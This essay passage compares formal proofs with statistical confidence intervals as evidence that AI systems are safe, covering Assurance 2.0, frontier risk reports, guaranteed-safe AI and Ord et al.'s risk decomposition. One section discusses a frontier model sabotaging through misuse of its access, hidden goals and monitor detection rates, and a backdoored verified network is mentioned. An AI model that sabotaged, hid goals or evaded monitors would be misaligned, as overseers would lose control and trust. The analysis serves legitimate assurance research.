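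For a machine-learning system, the network could be channel A and a short verified program could be channel B. This works best where a few reliable measurements define danger, such as the temperature in a reactor. In the braking example, channel B might stop the car whenever radar reports an obstacle within stopping distance. The channel would be imperfect if the radar missed some pedestrians, even if its code had no errors. Certifiers may also give less credit for such a design than the formula suggests. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that EASA will not lower a network's assurance level merely because it is part of a larger system.

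Rushby has used the same idea to explain how DO-178C can support a claim about 10⁻⁹ at all. If the software is perfect with probability P, and otherwise fails at a rate of r per hour, the chance of n hours without a failure is

P + (1 − P)(1 − r)ⁿ

The first term does not shrink as n grows. If the development process justifies a P of 90%, the chance that a fleet never suffers a failure is at least 90%, however long it flies. A clean test record alone cannot support a comparable claim, so almost all of this confidence comes from P, which is based on judgement about the process.

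### Doubts in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument from such evidence to the claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Robin Bloomfield and Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, a method for writing and reviewing safety cases, partly to stop authors from collecting only favourable evidence. Its central tool is the defeater, a specific reason a step in the argument might be wrong.

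A developer might claim, at 95% confidence, that a road-scene classifier fails on at most 0.1% of pictures. A reviewer might record three defeaters: the test archive contains no snow, neighbouring frames are not independent, and the labellers made mistakes. The developer can answer the first by restricting the system to places without snow, the second by testing one frame from each journey, and the third by having a second team relabel a sample. Each answer becomes part of the case, and reviewers can raise defeaters against it too.

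Bloomfield and Rushby require the argument to be "indefeasible", meaning that reviewers can think of no realistic new information that would change the decision. They accept that some doubts will remain, but the developer has to list these openly and assess what harm each could do. If the harm could be serious, the developer has to change the system or the argument. Minor doubts may stay unless there are so many that they add up to a serious one.

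Reviewers also want evidence that distinguishes a claim from its alternatives. A run of 300 tests with no failures is about 20 times more likely if the failure rate is 0.01% than if it is 1% (97% versus 4.9%). But it is only 1.03 times more likely at 0.01% than at 0.02%, so the tests barely distinguish those two rates. A reviewer who checks only whether the result agrees with the claim would miss this difference.

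Assurance 2.0 deals with the assumptions that δ and α leave out but does not turn them into a probability. Two competent reviewers can disagree about whether a doubt is minor, and a defeater that nobody thinks of does not appear in the case.

### Risk reports for frontier models

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have begun to publish arguments of this kind. Anthropic's February 2026 sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 considers whether the model might, on its own initiative, misuse its access inside an organisation in ways that raise the risk of a later catastrophe. The company judges this risk to be very low but not negligible, and gives no failure rate or confidence level for that conclusion.

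The argument does use numbers to support some lower-level claims, since testers can count how often a model completes a hidden harmful task in a staged setting and how often a monitor detects it. The claims that the model has no consistent hidden goals, and that the tests would have revealed any, rest on expert judgement about several kinds of evidence. METR reviewed an earlier report in the series and agreed with its overall conclusion but not with all of its reasoning.

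The difficulty is easiest to see as a product:

risk = probability that the model attempts sabotage × probability that the safeguards miss it

Testers can estimate the second factor, at least for staged attempts. As with a judge of harmful answers, catching all of 59 randomly chosen attempts would put an upper bound of 5% on the share missed. No comparable sample exists for the first factor, because nobody can draw at random from the situations that might lead the model to make an attempt in a future deployment. Without an upper bound on the first factor, the product can be as high as 5%.

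The code of practice that accompanies the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models allows such judgements, since it lets developers express estimates of large-scale risks in numbers, words or both. The Royal Statistical Society's *AI is Statistics* recommends that regulators adopt a common statistical framework for evaluating AI systems, with required statements of uncertainty, separate subgroup results and robustness tests. Under such a framework, a risk report would include an interval around the monitor's 59 catches, but the probability of an attempt would still be a judgement.

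## Whether a stated residual risk is more honest than a proof

A developer who reports "at most one failure in 10,000, at 95% confidence" admits that the system can fail. A developer who reports "proved" seems to admit nothing. The contrast suggests that confidence intervals are the more honest kind of evidence. Written out, the argument is:

1. A proof about a system depends on a mathematical model of it, a specification, and an implementation that matches the model.
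2. Any of the three can be wrong, and the proof includes no probability that one of them is.
3. A confidence interval includes a failure rate above zero and a probability of error.
4. Evidence with a figure for the remaining risk tells readers more about that risk than evidence without one.
5. An interval is therefore more honest than a proof about the risk that remains.

The verified networks and programs that failed in practice support the first two premises. The third and fourth are much weaker.

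### Two narrower claims

Levy and Perl call the public authority's choice of δ "explicit rather than implicit, and therefore more honest", but they are comparing it with a speed limit, not with a formal proof. When society sets a speed limit, it accepts a certain number of road deaths without naming the number. An authority that set δ at zero and demanded a proof would be just as explicit as one that chose a higher δ. Elsewhere, Levy and Perl describe formal verification as "the ultimate mathematical guarantee".

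Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, favour statistics because they think nothing stronger is feasible. They contrast a "binary" view, on which engineers can find a definite boundary between safe and unsafe operation, with a "probabilistic" view, on which engineers measure safety by observed frequencies. They accept that a guarantee of no failures would be stronger, but consider it out of reach because the environment is too uncertain. In the notation used so far, they aim for

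Pr[failure rate ≤ δ] > 1 − α

They doubt that a neural network can achieve even this alone, because its failures are too easy to find. They therefore add a runtime monitor, a second program that checks each decision:

1. The monitor records the network's features for past inputs, and whether each decision was right.
2. It groups similar records and draws a box around each group, marked as good or bad.
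3. It accepts a new decision that falls in a good box and rejects one that falls in a bad box.

The guarantee would need a bound on the error rate inside each box and another on how reliably the monitor recognises future inputs. Bensalem and colleagues leave combining these bounds to future work, so their paper outlines how to reach a statistical guarantee but does not provide one. This approach also needs a lot of data. By the zero-failure formula, 299 correct decisions without an error in a good box bound its error rate at 1% with 95% confidence. For 100 boxes to all meet that bound with 95% confidence overall, each would need about 757 correct decisions, on fresh records rather than those used to construct the box.

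The argument that the environment is too uncertain for a proof is reasonable for a car on a public road but too sweeping for components, since researchers have proved properties of the ACAS Xu networks. A stated residual risk also depends on the distribution of inputs in operation, which engineers will have trouble knowing if the environment is that uncertain.

### The case for proof

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion because they have an adversary in mind. They are concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks, and with people who might misuse it. Such an adversary could manipulate beliefs and manufacture evidence. "The only absolutely trustable information comes from mathematical proof", they write, while evaluations can reveal problems but never show that there are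 none. Their main argument has four steps:

1. By a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel, any statement that is true in every model of a formal theory has a proof.
2. A computer has a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it.
3. A sufficiently powerful AGI may find that way, and a malicious one will use it.
4. Society therefore needs technology for which a safety proof exists.

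The second step concerns whether a proof exists, not whether anyone has found one. A property can be true even if its shortest proof is too long for any computer to write down, so the lack of a known proof does not mean there is a flaw. The theorem also applies only to the formal description of the computer, which does not cover an attacker who heats the chip or spoofs a sensor.

Tegmark and Omohundro anticipate such attacks and want hardware that detects tampering and will not run any program without a valid safety proof. One open problem they list is how to bound the error when a formal model approximates a physical device. AI systems would write the programs and proofs, but people would write the proof checker, which can be short. One existing checker for general mathematics has 300 lines of code. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the most powerful systems in use would not be neural networks,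 because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. Their proposal is therefore a plan for building different systems and offers no proof about today's models.

The advantage they claim for proof against an attacker is real, but only within the specified set of inputs.

### Proofs whose conclusion is a probability

The choice between a proof and a stated risk is partly a false one. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that developers equip AI systems with a quantitative guarantee made from three parts:

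- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which shows how far the system meets the specification, assuming that the world model is right.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10. A verifier at level 9 proves an upper bound on the probability of failure, and that bound can be zero. A proof that failure is impossible is therefore the same kind of result as a proof that its probability is at most one in a million. Tegmark and Omohundro likewise want research on proofs that the probability of bad outcomes is below a limit.

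Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of two redundant sensors whose failure rates are multiplied to get the chance that both fail. This calculation is a proof whose conclusion is a residual risk, but it assumes that the failures are independent, an assumption that Butler and Finelli criticised.

Dalrymple and colleagues also show how doubt about the world model can enter the result. Suppose that the model is wrong with probability at most q at each step of a task. A system that provably meets its specification for n steps within the model then meets it in reality with probability at least

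(1 − q)ⁿ

If q, the chance of a modelling error at each step, is one in 10,000, the chance of no error in 1,000 steps is 90.5%. The residual risk can therefore be as high as 9.5% even though the proved risk is zero. Reducing the residual risk to one in 10,000 would require a q of about one in ten million, and showing that by direct testing would take about 30 million independent steps without a modelling error. The proof moves the statistical problem from the AI system to the world model. This can still be worthwhile, because several systems can share one world model and experts can inspect it.

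### Objections to the world model

Critics of these proposals object, much as Fetzer did, that proofs concern symbols and not the physical world. They add that biology has no complete set of rules, that nobody can measure the starting state of a human body in enough detail, and that a customer cannot easily tell whether the machine they have is the one in the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that machines for making DNA should not operate without a proof of safety. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares what such proofs would require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He favours using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), says that a proof based on current physics could lose its relevance when physicists revise their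 theories.

Supporters reply that engineers would design systems to be easy to verify instead of trying to verify existing ones, and would begin with properties that are easy to specify, such as that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials. This is a good answer for properties of the software itself. Proving that a program never harms anything outside it is much harder, because the proof needs a description of the outside world.

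Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model:

- A world model can include its own uncertainty. It can describe a person, for example, by a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier then checks every one.
- An AI system that could reliably carry out complicated plans would itself show that sufficiently accurate models are possible.
- Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit.

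The reply about complicated plans is the least convincing. A system with a harmful goal needs only one plan that works, but a safety proof has to cover every plan that might work. The last reply bears directly on honesty. Engineers have to write down their assumptions to build a world model, whereas a tester can calculate a confidence interval without doing so. The list will still omit any assumption the engineers made without noticing.

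### What the error probability leaves out

According to the third premise, the confidence interval comes with a probability of error, but α covers only one kind of error. The table shows which doubts each kind of evidence takes into account.

| Source of doubt | Proof | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| An unlucky sample | Does not arise | Yes, through α |
| Inputs outside the specification or sampling frame | No | No |
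| A wrong definition of failure, or wrong labels | No | No |
| Differences between the model and the running program | No | Yes, if testers run the actual program |
| An opponent who chooses the inputs | Yes, within the specified set | No |
| Later changes in the system or its use | No | No |

The interval does better in one row and the proof does better in two. Neither quantifies the other doubts. Levy and Perl acknowledge one such doubt about their own certificate, which their δ does not include. If the authority chooses the wrong set of perturbations, the developer will comply with a flawed measure and the system may still be unsafe.

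The fourth premise has a clear counterexample in particle physics. Before the Large Hadron Collider began operating, some people feared that its collisions might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. The paper objects that the chance of an error in such an estimate is far larger than the estimate itself. Although 10⁻⁴⁰ is above zero, a reader who took it as the whole risk would be no better informed than one who was told that the disaster was impossible.

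### How readers misread intervals

A stated risk helps only readers who understand it. Morey and colleagues (2016) describe several common misreadings of confidence intervals. One is to take the confidence level as the probability that a particular interval contains the true value. Another is to take a narrow interval as a sign of precise knowledge.

The first misreading could seriously mislead a regulator. Suppose that developers submit 1,000 systems for a certificate that requires 3,000 tests without a failure, which bounds the failure rate at 0.1% with 95% confidence. Of these systems, 100 have a failure rate of 0.01% and 900 have a rate of 0.11%, slightly over the limit. About 74 of the 100 good systems will pass. Each of the other 900 has only a 3.7% chance of passing, but about 33 of them will pass too. Nearly a third of the certificates are then false. This is consistent with the 95%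 confidence level, which means that a system above the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing, not that 95% of certified systems meet the limit.

Specialists can also leave out the confidence level. Dalrymple and colleagues write that after a million safe miles, a car's failure rate is "probably" less than one in a million. A car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37% chance of driving a million miles safely, so the confidence in that bound is only 63%. At 95% confidence, the bound is three failures per million miles.

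Some readers may mistake an α of 5% for a 5% chance of disaster, but the error it measures mostly concerns systems whose failure rate is just above the limit. Errors in the sampling frame or the labels are more dangerous, because the true failure rate could then be almost anything.

### Splitting the risk in two

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, provide a way to put both kinds of evidence on the same scale. They studied calculations of very unlikely catastrophes, such as a disaster at a particle collider. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument about it is sound. Then

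P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A)

A report gives only P(X | A), the probability of a catastrophe X if the report's argument A is sound. Suppose this probability is one in a billion, the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is one in 1,000. The overall probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

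Ord and colleagues note that a claim of impossibility is the special case where P(X | A) = 0, and the formula shows that there can still be a real risk. A proof of safety likewise sets the first term to zero and leaves the second unchanged.

Suppose the developer of a road-scene classifier has either a proof that the classifier never makes a certain error or a test that bounds the rate of that error at δ = 10⁻⁴, or 0.01%. In each case, there is a 1% chance that an important assumption is false. The table shows the overall failure rate for three possible failure rates when an assumption is false, treating the test's bound δ as the true rate when the assumptions hold.

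| Failure rate if the assumptions are false | Overall, with the proof | Overall, with the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001% | 0.011% |
| 1% | 0.010% | 0.020% |
| 10% | 0.100% | 0.110% |

In the last row, the 1% chance that an assumption is false accounts for all of the risk with the proof and 91% of it with the test. The headline figures, zero and 0.01%, leave this risk out. A 10% failure rate is not extreme when an assumption is false, since the backdoored network that had passed verification could be made to fail on every picture. In the first row, where a false assumption does little damage, the proof leaves about a tenth of the risk that the test does.

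In the last row, reducing doubt about the assumptions would help more than running more tests. Ten times as many tests would reduce δ to 0.001% but lower the overall rate only from 0.110% to 0.101%. Halving the doubt about the assumptions would lower the overall rate to 0.060%.

A 1% doubt about a software proof is not excessive. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. In hospitals, where a mistake can kill, 1% to 2% of drug administrations involve a dose error. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. None of these rates applies directly to software proofs, but they make it hard to justify a doubt far below 1% without a specific reason.

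Ord and colleagues divide the chance that an argument is sound into three factors:

P(A) = P(theory is adequate) × P(model is adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation is correct)

For a verified network, the theory might be an account of how the chip does arithmetic, the model might be the specification and its input set, and the calculation might be the verifier's search. If their probabilities of being correct are 99.9%, 99% and 99.9%, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 1.2%. A perfect proof checker would reduce that only to about 1.1%, because most of the risk comes from the model.

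Ord and colleagues accept that a flawed argument can generally overstate a risk as easily as understate it. But when the reported probability is extremely low, they argue, a flawed argument is more likely to have understated the risk, because nearly any other value is higher. If a proof puts the risk at zero, the true value cannot be lower.

A second, independent argument cannot remove all doubt about a system's safety, but it can make that doubt much smaller. If a developer has both a proof and a test, and each independently has a 1% chance of resting on false assumptions, there is only one chance in 10,000 that both do. If the system would then fail 10% of the time, the overall failure rate is about 0.001%, roughly a hundredth of the rate with either kind of evidence alone. But a 0.5% chance that an assumption common to both is false, such as the definition of a pedestrian, would by itself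 keep the overall rate at 0.05%.

### The version that survives

Confidence intervals and formal proofs can both be reported honestly or misleadingly. A developer who publishes δ, α, the sampling frame and the labelling rules is more honest than one who calls a system "verified" without stating the conditions. Likewise, a developer who publishes a proof with its specification and assumptions is more honest than one who claims "at most 0.01%" based on an archive that nobody outside the company has seen.

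Levy and Perl's narrower claim also holds. An authority that publishes the failure rate it will tolerate gives the public something to dispute, whether the developer meets that limit with a proof or a test. However, δ should be called "residual risk" only if it comes with at least a rough estimate of the chance that the assumptions are false.

The developer cannot derive all of that estimate from the argument itself. Ord and colleagues point out that an argument can allow for errors in some of its parts, for example by reaching the same conclusion in two ways, but it cannot fully allow for the possibility that it is itself flawed. Allowing for that possibility requires a second argument about the first, preferably written by someone else.
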